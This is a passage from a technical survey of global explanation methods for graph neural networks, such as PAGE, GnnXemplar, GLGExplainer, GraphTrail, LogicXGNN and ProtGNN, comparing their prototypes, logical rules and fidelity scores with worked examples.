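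GIN-Graph therefore learns what real graphs look like. It is a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish generated graphs from training graphs, and a generator learns to produce graphs that the discriminator accepts and that the explained GNN assigns to the target class. GIN-Graph then filters the results by their number of edges per node, x, which must lie within three standard deviations of the average for the class. It ranks them by a validation score:

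$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}, \qquad d = e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here s is the similarity to the average embedding, p is the class probability, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x. For non-mutagenic molecules, μ is 1.12 and σ is 0.044. A chain of 20 atoms has 19 bonds, so x is 0.95 and d is about 0.0006. Even with s at 0.9 and p at 1, the chain's validation score is only 0.08.

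The same filter would also reject many good explanations. A lone nitro group has two bonds and three atoms, so x is 0.67, far below the average of 1.10 for whole molecules in MUTAG. The score therefore favours graphs that resemble complete inputs. To produce smaller explanations, GIN-Graph can first prune the training graphs, using the GNN's predictions to decide which nodes to drop. After pruning, it generated all four coloured motifs correctly.

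On MUTAG, GIN-Graph's 100 best graphs for "mutagenic" had an average validation score of 0.88, against 0.42 for GNNInterpreter. On two classes of a dataset about coloured cycles, GIN-Graph's ten best graphs scored below 0.01. The paper still describes the examples it shows for those classes as acceptable, so either the examples are poor or the score is a poor measure of their quality.

Generators also seem hard to reproduce. *GNNInterpreter* reports training its own GCN on XGNN's cyclic and acyclic graphs and, after much tuning, being unable to get XGNN to build anything larger than two nodes. *GIN-Graph* reports trying 1,000 combinations of settings for GNNInterpreter without obtaining valid graphs for several classes. Its tests lacked the original datasets, so the comparison may be unfair to GNNInterpreter. But someone who runs one of these methods on a new network and gets a strange graph,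 or none, will often be unable to tell whether the network or the generator is at fault.

### PAGE: what the typical graphs have in common

In *PAGE*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2022) assume that the pattern they want is already in the training set, so they search for it there in two phases instead of generating it.

In its first phase, PAGE clusters the embeddings of all the graphs that the network assigns to a class. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. PAGE then keeps the k graphs nearest the centre of each cluster, usually with k = 3.

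The second phase looks for a subgraph that those k graphs share. PAGE takes one node from each graph and scores how well they match, by multiplying their embeddings entry by entry and adding up the result:

$$s(v_1, \dots, v_k) = \sum_{i} v_{1,i}\, v_{2,i} \cdots v_{k,i}$$

In the worked example, the nitrogen's final embedding was (4, 4) and each oxygen's was (2, 3). Three nitrogens, one from each of three molecules, score 4³ + 4³ = 128. Three oxygens score 2³ + 3³ = 35, which is less than the 80 that two nitrogens and an oxygen get. This happens because larger embedding values produce higher raw scores. PAGE therefore normalises the scores and discards any combination of nodes with different features.

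PAGE starts from the best match and moves to neighbouring nodes in all k graphs at once, always taking the best-matching combination, until the subgraphs reach a set size. It then runs the network being explained on each of the k subgraphs and keeps the one with the highest probability. It repeats the search from several starting points, five in the experiments, and uses the best result as the prototype graph.

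The comparison with XGNN covers six datasets, five of which have a definite motif. In the table, overlap is the number of nodes and edges that the prototype shares with that motif, divided by the number that appear in either. The dataset that Shin and colleagues call MUTAG is Mutagenicity, which contains 4,337 molecules.

| Dataset | Overlap: PAGE / XGNN | Faithfulness: PAGE / XGNN |
|---|---|---|
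| BA-house | 0.52 / 0.25 | 0.73 / −0.40 |
| BA-grid | 0.86 / 0.32 | 0.56 / −0.16 |
| Benzene | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.24 / −0.31 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.91 / 0.69 | 0.44 / 0.25 |
| Solubility | 0.33 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

PAGE's prototypes come closer to the motif than XGNN's in every case. On Benzene, where the label depends on a ring of six carbons, XGNN produced six carbon atoms but never closed the ring. PAGE has an advantage because it extracts its prototypes from graphs that contain the motif. Its search is also easier than usual on the two synthetic datasets, because each node's features record whether the node belongs to the motif or to the random part of the graph.

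"Faithfulness" in this table measures whether more accurate networks give the explanation a higher probability. Shin and colleagues tested this on a series of networks trained on data with up to half the labels corrupted. A prototype that shows the true motif will usually score well, because accurate networks tend to recognise that motif. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the prototype describes a particular network, especially one that has learned something other than the motif.

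PAGE fails when the graphs in a class share no subgraph. Shin and colleagues tried it on a network that classified sentences, represented as graphs of words, by sentiment. They could run only the first phase, which selected representative sentences, most of them very short.

### GnnXemplar: typical nodes and written rules

Large networks of documents or users have the same problem, since two neighbourhoods are almost never identical. *GnnXemplar* (NeurIPS 2025, oral) explains node classification on such graphs using exemplars, which are real nodes typical of many others.

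For each training node, GnnXemplar lists the five nodes with the closest embeddings among those with the same predicted class. A node covers the nodes whose lists it appears on. GnnXemplar repeatedly picks as an exemplar the node that covers the most nodes not yet covered, until the exemplars cover 95 per cent of the training set. Finding the best set is NP-hard, but this greedy procedure always covers at least 63 per cent as many nodes as the best set of the same size.

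A large language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a rule for each exemplar. It receives descriptions of 50 nodes that the exemplar covers and 50 that it doesn't, including their features and the classes that the GNN predicts for the nodes around them. From some of these descriptions, it writes a short Python function that should return "true" for the covered nodes and "false" for the rest. It revises the function for up to five rounds, based on which nodes the function got wrong, and then translates it into English. The explanation of a class is the list of its exemplars' rules, and a node belongs to the class if it satisfies any of them.

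*GnnXemplar* measures fidelity as the share of test nodes for which the rules agree with the GNN, unlike Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. Fidelity ranged from 0.78 on a network of Wikipedia articles to 0.93 on a synthetic graph with planted houses. The researchers also adapted three methods designed for classifying small graphs, including GNNInterpreter. None exceeded 0.56, and on several datasets they ran out of memory or produced nothing usable. The comparison mostly confirms that motif methods don't suit large graphs.

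A rule that agrees with a network can still be hard to use as an explanation. In the synthetic graph, one rule classifies a node as outside any house if at least six of its neighbours are also outside. The GNN also predicts the neighbours' classes, so the rule explains one prediction using others.

The researchers asked 60 people with a background in computing or engineering to each compare five pairs of explanations, one a written rule and the other a drawing of a subgraph. Participants preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons, and 45 of the 60 chose it in most of their comparisons. The preference was weakest, at 36 to 24, for a pair in which the researchers had deliberately chosen a small and simple drawing. Participants reported only which version they found more helpful. The study did not test their understanding by asking them to use the explanations to predict what the network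 would do.

### DGPExplainer: prototypes that unfold over time

Some graphs change, such as the pattern of connected activity in a brain during a scan. A network for such data takes a sequence of snapshots, and the order of events may decide the class. Hu, Fan and Li (2026), in *DGPExplainer*, extend prototypes to this case in four steps:

1. A local explainer (PGExplainer, in their experiments) picks out the important time points and the important subgraph at each of them.
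2. A second model learns a set of prototype vectors and matches each connected piece of those subgraphs to one of them. Each snapshot then becomes a row of 0s and 1s that records which prototypes are present. The second model trains to reproduce the original network's predictions from these rows.
3. A sequence model learns which rows tend to follow which in each class, much as a language model learns which words follow which, and writes several new sequences for the class.
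4. DGPExplainer replaces each prototype vector in these sequences with the nearest real subgraph, runs the original network on the results, and keeps the sequence with the prediction closest to the target class.

The method therefore takes real pieces and generates only their order. To test it, Hu and colleagues built 1,000 sequences in which a house, a wheel and a 3 × 3 grid appear one after another. The order determines the class, with one order for each of three classes and the remaining three orders for the fourth. The network they explain is 96 per cent accurate on this task. On brain scans of 667 people with and without autism it is only 71 per cent accurate, so even a perfect explanation of the network would be a doubtful guide to autism.

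One of their measures, also called fidelity, is whether the network assigns the explanation to the intended class. DGPExplainer already chooses its sequence by that criterion, so a high score is partly a result of that choice. Another measure, completeness, is the share of the six correct orders that the explanations contain. This is a harder test because one sequence per class would cover at most four of the six.

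DGPExplainer also depends on its first step. If PGExplainer marks the wrong subgraphs, the later steps can only summarise those wrong subgraphs. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a post-hoc prototype may be an artefact of the method that extracted it.

### When the graph is unlike any real input

The graph with the highest probability may be very different from any graph the network will be used on. For example, the small network in the worked example gives the nitro fragment a probability of 0.73 but gives a ring of four oxygen atoms 0.99. A search limited to four atoms would rank the ring above the nitro fragment, even though the ring contains no nitrogen and matches no molecule in the training data.

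XGNN addresses this by imposing rules, but the ring passes the valency rule because each oxygen has two bonds. GNNInterpreter's cosine term works better in principle. Suppose the average embedding of the class points in the same direction as the nitro fragment's embedding, (10, 12). The ring's embedding is (0, 36), so its cosine is 0.77, against 1 for the fragment. But the ring's score before conversion to a probability is 4.8, against 1.0 for the fragment. The fragment therefore scores higher overall only if the cosine term's weight μ is more than 16, and nobody knows the right weight in advance for a real network.

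A heavy weight also has a drawback. *GIN-Graph* examined a network that had learned the four coloured motifs, and found that removing the motifs cut its accuracy on those classes from over 99 per cent to below 0.2 per cent, so the network clearly relied on them. But the embedding of each motif on its own lay well outside the cluster of graphs that contained it. A term that rewards closeness to the average graph therefore pulls the search away from the motif it should find.

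GnnXemplar avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs because its exemplars are real nodes in their actual surroundings. PAGE avoids it only partly. Its prototypes are real subgraphs, but it chooses among them by the probability that the network gives to each one in isolation. A carbon ring cut out of its molecule is as unfamiliar to the network here as it is when a researcher computes Fidelity−.

Whether an unrealistic graph is a problem depends on what it is used for. The oxygen ring is useless for showing how the network normally recognises mutagens, but it accurately shows that the network would accept an oxygen ring. The graph for House-X was valuable because it was wrong, and filtering out every graph that didn't resemble the training data might have removed it.

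### When a class has several patterns

One graph can show only one way of belonging to a class. If a network has learned that graphs in a class contain exactly two motifs, a graph showing one pair of motifs leaves out the other two possible pairs.

Generators can produce several graphs, either by starting from different atoms, as XGNN does, or by drawing repeatedly, as GNNInterpreter does. Drawing repeatedly helps less than it seems to, because GNNInterpreter samples each edge independently, so its probabilities can't restrict the draws to either a house or a grid. If it gave the edges of both motifs a probability of one half, most draws would contain fragments of each. Rerunning it from new starting values may find other patterns, but the method doesn't indicate when it has found them all.

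PAGE handles a class with several patterns by clustering its graphs' embeddings and finding a prototype for each cluster. In BA-house, some positive graphs contain one house and others contain two, although the label doesn't distinguish them. Their embeddings still fell into separate clusters, and PAGE returned a single house for one and a double house for the other. When Shin and colleagues gave PAGE only ten random graphs and skipped the clustering, it found a complete single house in four of five trials and the double house in none. PAGE must be given the number of patterns in advance, which Shin and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. On an unfamiliar dataset, that number is one of the things an explanation should reveal.

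GnnXemplar handles this best, because it keeps adding exemplars until they cover nearly the whole training set and joins their rules with "or". This makes the explanation longer. A node appears on five lists on average, so covering 950 of 1,000 nodes would take 190 average nodes. The greedy procedure needs fewer because it picks nodes that appear on far more lists than average, but each exemplar still adds a rule to read. The 5 per cent of nodes left uncovered are also likely to be the unusual ones, and could easily include a rare exception to the network's general behaviour.

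### When typical features are not the deciding ones

A selected prototype shows what the members of a class have in common, which may include many features that the network ignores. For example, PAGE's prototypes for Mutagenicity contain both carbon rings and nitro groups. Carbon rings are also common in harmless molecules, and the prototype does not show which of the two features led to the prediction.

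Shin and colleagues respond by running local explainers on the prototypes themselves and measuring how much of the importance falls on nodes in the true motif. For GNNExplainer, this share was 85 per cent on BA-house and 70 per cent on Benzene. They also repeated the measurement with the untrained network and found that training had raised GNNExplainer's shares by only about 5 per cent and 2 per cent in relative terms. Most of the agreement therefore has nothing to do with what the network learned. It probably arises because most of the prototype's nodes belong to the motif, so even evenly spread importance would mostly fall there. Another explainer, Input×Gradient, gives stronger support on BA-house, where its share rose from 35 to 91 per cent with training, but on Benzene its share fell slightly.

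GnnXemplar's rules have to separate the nodes that an exemplar covers from those it doesn't, so features common to both groups are no use. One case suggests that the rules describe the GNN and not just the data. In a graph of users of a question-and-answer site, inactive users are mostly connected to active ones, but the rule for the inactive class described users surrounded by other inactive users. The researchers checked the GNN's predictions and found that it was wrongly classifying the active neighbours of inactive users as inactive, so the rule had reproduced the GNN's error. The rule could still be relying on a feature that only correlates with the one the GNN uses, and *GnnXemplar* concedes that a method with access only to embeddings cannot show how features and structure combine inside the GNN.

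GCFExplainer, the global counterfactual explainer that Huang, Kosan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses contrasting graphs rather than typical ones. If one graph that the network classifies as harmless lies within a few edits of a hundred mutagenic molecules, it can stand for all hundred, and the edits show what would change the prediction. For the four-atom nitro fragment, such a graph is the same fragment with one oxygen missing, which gets a probability of 0.33. The two graphs differ only in that oxygen, so the comparison gives no reason to credit the carbon. However, it leaves out everything the two graphs share. This rightly excludes a carbon ring that makes no difference, but here it also excludes the nitrogen, which contributes to the prediction.

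The House-X experiment tests more directly what a network relies on. The researchers turned a picture into a guess about the network's rule, built graphs that satisfied the guess without containing the true motif, and counted how often the network accepted them. The same procedure works however the picture was produced. For example, one could attach PAGE's carbon ring to thousands of harmless molecules, do the same with its nitro group, and see which addition changes the predictions.

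## Global explanations built by combining local ones into rules

A rule with "and", "or" and "not" can express that two motifs matter only together, or that a third cancels their effect, which a prototype graph cannot. For some restricted networks, such rules follow provably from the weights. For an ordinary GNN, researchers have to fit a rule to the network's outputs. They usually start from explanations of many single predictions, sort the highlighted parts into a few recurring kinds, and search for a rule that combines those kinds. The resulting rule can be wrong, so researchers measure its fidelity, which is the share of inputs for which the rule and the network give the same class.

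### GLGExplainer: from highlighted pieces to a formula

GLGExplainer, by Azzolin and colleagues, works in five steps:

1. PGExplainer gives every edge in every graph a weight. GLGExplainer removes the edges with low weights, and each connected piece that remains is one local explanation.
2. A small GNN converts each piece into an embedding of ten numbers.
3. GLGExplainer assigns each embedding to the nearest of a few learned prototype vectors. The pieces that share a vector form a concept.
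4. Each graph becomes a list of 0s and 1s that records which concepts its pieces belong to. A second small network learns to predict, from this list alone, which class the original GNN chose.
5. Each list that the second network assigns to a class becomes one clause. With two concepts, the list (1, 0) becomes P₀ ∧ ¬P₁. Joining the clauses with "or" gives the formula for the class.

In step 3, an embedding e belongs to prototype vector $p_i$ to the degree

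$$d(p_i, e) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}, \qquad s_i = \frac{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert e-p_i\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant. If the squared distances to two vectors are 0.01 and 4, then s is about 101 for the near one and 1.25 for the far one, and the near one gets 99 per cent. GLGExplainer then rounds the largest share to 1 and the others to 0. Without the rounding, the second network still matched the GNN well but its formulas did not, probably because it was also using the exact distances.

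Steps 2 to 4 train together. The loss rewards matching the GNN's predictions and keeps the prototype vectors close to real pieces, but nobody tells GLGExplainer which pieces look alike. For Mutagenicity, it learned two concepts. P₁ contains nitro groups and P₀ contains everything else that PGExplainer highlighted. With the negated terms written out, the formulas are

$$\text{mutagenic} \iff (P_1 \wedge \neg P_0) \vee (P_0 \wedge P_1), \qquad \text{harmless} \iff P_0 \wedge \neg P_1$$

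The first formula simplifies to P₁, so a molecule counts as mutagenic if it has a highlighted nitro group. Fidelity on test molecules was 0.81. The nitro concept partly reflects what Azzolin and colleagues expected to find, since they chose the edge-weight cut-off that best recovered the known motifs.

On BAMultiShapes, where they used no such knowledge, test fidelity was 0.96. The formula for the positive class has nine clauses over six concepts. Eight clauses are pairs of concepts, but the ninth is a single concept, P₂, which contains pieces that already include at least two motifs. Such pieces occur only in positive graphs. The clustering therefore combined the motifs, which the formula was supposed to do. Training favours any cluster that helps predict the class, so a concept can represent the class itself rather than a shape.

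In a validation test, using two prototype vectors instead of six lowered fidelity only from 0.95 to 0.93. But concept purity, the share of a cluster's pieces that belong to its most common motif, fell from 0.84 to 0.42. A formula built from two such mixed concepts matches the network well but reveals very little about which motifs the network uses.

The formula also inherits PGExplainer's errors. P₁ is true only when PGExplainer highlights a nitro group, so it is false for a molecule whose nitro group PGExplainer missed. Random mistakes make the concepts less distinct and lower fidelity, so Azzolin and colleagues suggest that fidelity could measure the quality of the local explanations. Systematic mistakes are harder to catch. If PGExplainer highlighted a carbon ring whenever the network predicted "mutagenic" and never otherwise, the rule "carbon ring means mutagenic" would have perfect fidelity,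 whatever features the network used.

### GraphTrail: rules over computation trees

In *GRAPHTRAIL*, Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues could not reproduce GLGExplainer's fidelity scores. Their rerun gave 0.48 on BAMultiShapes and 0.62 on Mutagenicity, and they report that test data had leaked into the original Mutagenicity experiment. They also replaced each concept with the subgraph that represents it in the printed explanation, and checked whether the input contained that subgraph. Fidelity then fell to 0.00 on BAMultiShapes and 0.53 on Mutagenicity.

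GraphTrail uses no local explainer. After L rounds of message passing, a node's embedding depends only on its computation tree, which lists the node's neighbours, their neighbours and so on to depth L. A graph with n nodes has n of these trees but up to 2^n subgraphs, so searching trees leaves far fewer candidates. GraphTrail ranks the trees by Shapley value, which measures how much each tree improves the network's output when the network pools only nodes with the chosen trees. An evolutionary search then combines the best trees into a formula, minimising the number of mismatches with the network's predictions plus a penalty for length.

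The ranking measures improvement against the correct labels rather than the network's own predictions, so it could overlook trees that cause the network's mistakes.

GraphTrail's fidelity was 0.87 on BAMultiShapes and 0.72 on Mutagenicity. Chemists have identified eight groups of atoms that together account for 75 per cent of the mutagens in Mutagenicity. The GraphTrail formula includes four of these groups, and fragments that could extend to two more.

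GraphTrail shows a tree to a person by drawing the neighbourhood that most often produces it, but different neighbourhoods can produce the same tree. In a triangle and in a ring of six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, so the trees are the same. Replacing one drawing with the other would change the explanation for a chemist but not its fidelity. Armgaan and colleagues call this a dilemma, because the trees are closer to the network's computation but people find subgraphs easier to read.

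### LogicXGNN: tying the symbols to structures

In *LOGICXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that earlier methods measure fidelity with abstract symbols, then show people subgraphs that may not correspond to those symbols. Their clearest example is BBBP, a dataset of molecules classified by whether they can cross the blood–brain barrier. GraphTrail's formula had a fidelity of 0.97 when they computed it over trees. But all the subgraphs GraphTrail drew were chemically invalid, and fidelity was 0.50 when they searched for those subgraphs in the molecules. GraphTrail gives a rule for only one class, so even a rule that never applies is correct for every molecule in the other class. Part of the failure is due to a programming error that mislabels atoms in the drawings, and a comment in GraphTrail's code marks the step as incorrect.

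LogicXGNN builds its rules from predicates, each of which combines two facts about a node:

- The first is the shape of the node's surroundings, out to as many edges as the GNN has rounds. LogicXGNN converts the shape, without atom types, into a code that is the same for all identical shapes.
- The second is a pattern of 0s and 1s. A decision tree finds a few positions in the graph embedding, each with a threshold, that are enough to predict the network's class. The pattern records whether the node's own embedding reaches each threshold.

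A graph satisfies a predicate if at least one of its nodes does. Another decision tree then predicts the network's class from the predicates, and each path through this tree becomes an "and" clause. With a tree three levels deep, the rule for "mutagenic" consists of three clauses joined by "or". One clause, $p_2 \wedge p_{38} \wedge p_{17}$, requires three predicates to be true, and each of the other two requires one to be true and two to be false.

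A graph follows exactly one path, so it cannot satisfy the rules for two classes at once. To make the predicates readable, LogicXGNN fits further decision trees that translate them into conditions on atoms and bonds. In a small demonstration, two predicates have the same shape and differ only in the type of the central node. The final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours.

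Geng and colleagues score all methods by data-grounded fidelity, which tests the explanation in the form people see. A graph counts as a mismatch if it satisfies the rules of both classes or of neither, so scores can fall below one half. The table compares data-grounded fidelity with fidelity over each method's internal symbols. Each cell gives the score on BAMultiShapes, then on Mutagenicity.

| Method | Who ran it | Internal symbols | Subgraphs as shown |
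|---|---|---|---|
| GLGExplainer | Azzolin and colleagues | 0.96 / 0.81 | Not reported |
| GLGExplainer | Armgaan and colleagues | 0.48 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.53 |
| GLGExplainer | Geng and colleagues | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.31 / 0.39 |
| GraphTrail | Armgaan and colleagues | 0.87 / 0.72 | Not reported |
| GraphTrail | Geng and colleagues | 0.85 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.66 |
| LogicXGNN | Geng and colleagues | Not reported | 0.83 / 0.81 |

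The results of the two GLGExplainer reruns are much closer to each other than to the original results. GLGExplainer's creators told Geng and colleagues that they also had trouble reproducing their own results because training involves so much randomness.

The last column favours LogicXGNN because its predicates count as present if a subgraph satisfies the translated conditions, whereas the other methods need an exact match with one drawn subgraph. Geng and colleagues also report LogicXGNN's best result over several tree depths. Its speed advantage is clearer, since it took about ten minutes on Mutagenicity and GraphTrail took more than five hours. Its subgraphs were also more stable, with 67 per cent appearing in all three runs on Mutagenicity, compared with 40 per cent for GLGExplainer and 38 per cent for GraphTrail. Each run retrained the GNN, so some variation is legitimate.

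### TreeX: rules that rebuild the network's scores

All these rules give only a class. TreeX, by Lu and colleagues, is meant to recover the network's scores as well. It clusters the GNN's node embeddings within each graph, then clusters the results across graphs to obtain concepts. Its rules have the form "(A or B) and not C", so one requirement can have several alternatives.

Each rule also has an embedding, a mixture of its concepts' embeddings with a minus sign for any concept that must be absent. TreeX passes a weighted sum of the active rules' embeddings to the GNN's final layers, and learns the weights by making the resulting scores resemble the GNN's.

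The rebuilt probabilities differed from the GNN's by an average of 0.03 on BA-2Motifs and about 0.20 on BAMultiShapes and Mutagenicity. Using the concepts without rules raised the last two averages to 0.44 and 0.32, so the rules help. But an error of 0.20 is large for a method that explains a prediction by switching off one rule and observing how the rebuilt score changes.

TreeX predicted the same class as the GNN for 89 per cent of BAMultiShapes graphs and 80 per cent of Mutagenicity molecules. Lu and colleagues compare these figures with LogicXGNN's data-grounded fidelity as if the two measures were equivalent, but the measures differ slightly because TreeX identifies a concept by its embedding, not by the subgraph shown to people.

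### Rules for classifying nodes

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) builds rules from local explanations that are provably sufficient. The method applies to simple graph convolution, the linear network in the citation example. In that example, "neuron" occurs three times, in the paper and two of its neighbours, and each occurrence adds 0.5 to the lead of machine learning over biology. "Protein" occurs once and subtracts 1, leaving a lead of 0.5.

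A sufficient explanation is a set of word occurrences that guarantees the prediction no matter which other words are deleted. In the worst case, every "neuron" outside the set is deleted and "protein" stays. The lead is then 0.5 if the set contains all three occurrences of "neuron", 0 if it contains two, and −0.5 if it contains one. The method accepts a lead of 0, so the minimal set contains two occurrences of "neuron". The method finds this set by removing each occurrence in turn and putting it back if the guarantee fails without it. The guarantee does not cover new neighbours.

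Cavalcante and Rocha generalise by replacing the neighbours' identities with distances, which gives predicates such as "'neuron' at distance 1". Decision trees then learn rules for each class. On benchmark datasets, fidelity was up to 30.2 per cent higher than LogicXGNN's, with up to 83.8 per cent fewer rules. However, *LOGICXGNN* only sketches how to extend its method to nodes.

The high fidelity is less impressive than it looks because the predicates already depend on the network's prediction. A predicate is true only if its word is in the node's explanation, and computing that explanation requires the prediction. Words that count against the predicted class are always deleted, so in the two-class example, explanations for machine learning can contain only "neuron", and explanations for biology only "protein". A rule that assigns the class based on the word could match the network almost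 every time, while omitting the comparison between the two words that decides the prediction. With more classes, the explanation reveals less about the prediction. The predicates also depend on the order of deletion, since the two remaining occurrences may both be in neighbours or one may be in the paper itself.

*GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) combines local explanations by averaging them. For each class, it selects ten varied nodes, starting with the one nearest the centre of the class in embedding space and repeatedly adding the node farthest from those already chosen. It explains each node with Integrated Gradients, which raises the features gradually from zero to their real values and adds up their effects on the class score. It then ranks the features by their average absolute effect over the ten nodes, and a language model turns the top 15 into a written rule.

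The average doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against the class. It also doesn't show whether two features matter only in combination, so any "and" in the written rule comes from the language model.

Sahoo and Mishra propose GRAFT mainly to detect networks that rely on irrelevant shortcuts. They added an artificial feature to 95 per cent of the nodes in one class and 5 per cent of the rest, then retrained the network. GRAFT ranked the feature first for that class in nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, and in the top three in the other two. But a feature this common would probably also rank near the top of a simple frequency count, which doesn't use the network. They also trained one simple classifier on the features GRAFT selected and another on the most frequent features. GRAFT's features gave higher accuracy on four of six datasets, with the largest gain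 on Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages (0.27 against 0.19). On a dataset with 8,415 features, the most frequent features gave higher accuracy (0.78 against 0.71).

### Matching the outputs without matching the computation

A rule that describes the data will also match most of an accurate network's predictions. One way to tell whether a rule describes the network or only the data is to score it against the true labels too. LogicXGNN's rules for NCI1 matched the network's predictions for 73.8 per cent of test molecules but the true labels for 63.6 per cent, which is good evidence that they describe the network.

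The evidence on BAMultiShapes is much weaker. Geng and colleagues report that LogicXGNN recovered the dataset's rule, which they give as "at least two motifs". But the GCN they were explaining was only 80.5 per cent accurate, so a rule that matched every label in the dataset would match only 80.5 per cent of the network's predictions. LogicXGNN's fidelity was barely higher, at 82.7 per cent.

Fidelity can also be high because a network's behaviour is trivial. On the same dataset, LogicXGNN's rules perfectly matched the predictions of two other architectures that were 47.5 per cent accurate. Those networks presumably gave every graph the same label, which is easy to capture in a rule.

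A rule that matches both the network's predictions and the labels may still describe a different computation from the one the network performs. For example, the rule might refer to grids and houses when the network only counts squares.

### Accuracy against length

Longer rules can usually match more predictions. GraphTrail's fidelity rises as it considers more trees and levels off at around 50 trees for most datasets. LogicXGNN's rule for the negative class of BAMultiShapes has ten clauses at a tree depth of five and uses predicates numbered as high as 4,495, although the dataset has only 1,000 graphs. The complete "two motifs" rule appears only at depth ten, where a tree can have up to 1,024 paths.

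LogicXGNN's rule for harmless molecules is longer than necessary. Two of its clauses are identical except that one requires p₁ and the other requires its absence, so p₁ makes no difference there. Longer rules are also not always more accurate. GLGExplainer's one-term nitro rule originally scored 0.81 on Mutagenicity, about the same as LogicXGNN and TreeX, though on different networks.

### A rule can be counted wrong

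The best argument for rules is that people can find these faults by counting. A rule gives a definite answer for each graph, so anyone can count how often it matches the network's answer. A picture of a typical mutagen doesn't allow a similar count, because it doesn't specify which other molecules the network should classify as mutagens. GraphTrail's drawings for BBBP might have looked plausible to someone who was not a chemist, but measuring the drop from 0.97 to 0.50 required no judgment of how they looked.

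This advantage requires terms that people can check without the explainer. A person can look for a nitro group in a molecule, but needs GLGExplainer to determine whether a highlighted piece is closest to P₁. Checkable terms also make a rule's mismatches useful. A nitro rule with a fidelity of 0.81 disagrees with the network on about one molecule in five, and a chemist can list those molecules and look for what else the network is using.

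## ProtGNN: classifying a graph by its likeness to learned prototypes

Most of the prototype graphs and rules described so far come from separate methods applied to a network after training, whereas ProtGNN builds prototypes into the network. It classifies a molecule by measuring how close the molecule's embedding is to each of a small set of learned prototype vectors, then adds up the results into a score for each class. Zhang, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *ProtGNN* (2022) and argued that its explanations are always faithful because the network uses them to classify. This is true of the vectors and scores, but people look at drawings of subgraphs, and it takes several steps to get from a vector to its drawing.

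### From past cases to parts of images

Case-based reasoning means solving a problem by recalling similar ones, as a doctor may diagnose a patient by remembering an earlier one with the same symptoms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built this idea into a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The network turned each image into 40 numbers, measured their distance from each of 15 learned prototype vectors, and computed the class from the distances alone. A second network, the decoder, turned the prototype vectors into pictures. Test accuracy was 99.22 per cent, compared with 99.23 per cent for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

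Those prototypes stood for whole images, and the decoder did not produce realistic pictures when researchers trained the model on natural photographs. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a classifier for 200 species of bird whose prototypes stand for parts of images and which has no decoder. ProtoPNet divides its internal representation of a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and compares each patch with prototype vectors for parts such as a head or a wing. In a step called projection, it replaces each prototype vector with the vector of the nearest patch in a real training photograph, and that patch serves as the picture of the prototype. When the network classified a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 for likeness to a prototype head and its wing 4.4 for likeness to a prototype wing, and both scores counted towards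 that species. Adding prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points and raised it with two of the six underlying networks.

Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, applied the idea to sequences such as restaurant reviews. They explain a prediction as a short sum, in which each prototype contributes its similarity to the input multiplied by its weight. In one example, a review praises the pizza but complains of slow service. Its similarity to a prototype about good food and bad service is 0.69, and that prototype has a weight of 2.1 for "negative", so it contributes 1.45. Its similarity to a prototype about slow service is 0.30, and that prototype has a weight of 1.1, so it contributes 0.33. ProtGNN explains its predictions in the same form, with subgraphs in place of reviews.

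### From a graph to a probability

ProtGNN starts with an ordinary GNN, such as a GCN or a GIN, which turns the input graph into one embedding h by taking the sum or maximum of its node embeddings. The next part, the prototype layer, holds a fixed number of vectors for each class, five in the experiments. For each prototype vector p, it computes

$$\text{sim}(p, h) = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad d^2 = \lVert p - h \rVert^2$$

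This is the logarithm of the ratio that GLGExplainer uses to assign pieces to concepts. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity falls quickly as the distance grows:

| Squared distance d² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 9.21 | 4.61 | 2.40 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

A perfect match scores 9.21, and the score never falls below zero. The values have no meaning outside the network because they depend on the scale of its embeddings and prototypes. Doubling the length of every embedding and prototype would quadruple all squared distances and lower the similarities without changing how the graphs relate to each other. Ming and colleagues instead used exp(−d²), which runs from 0 to 1 and is easier to read.

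The choice of similarity function also affects accuracy, at least for images. *Appendix for Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (2026) compares this logarithmic similarity with the cosine of the angle between the vectors, using ProtoPNet on the bird photographs. On one underlying network, accuracy was 69.2 per cent with the logarithm and 78.6 per cent with the cosine; on another, the figures were 69.2 and 73.4. Scaling all vectors to the same length before measuring the distance removed most of the difference in all but one case. Vector length could matter even more for graphs, because with sum pooling a larger molecule tends to have a longer embedding vector.

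For each class, ProtGNN's last layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. A prototype's weight starts at 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and training can then change it. Softmax turns the totals into probabilities. The following example uses two prototypes per class and the starting weights.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Added to "mutagenic" | Added to "harmless" |
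|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic 1 | 0.1 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Mutagenic 2 | 4 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Harmless 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Harmless 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 2.62 | 0.92 |

The totals differ by 1.70, so the probability of "mutagenic" is 1/(1 + e^−1.70) = 0.85. Nearly all of the mutagenic total comes from the first prototype. If that prototype had been at a squared distance of 1, the totals would have been equal.

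### Comparing a whole molecule with a part of one

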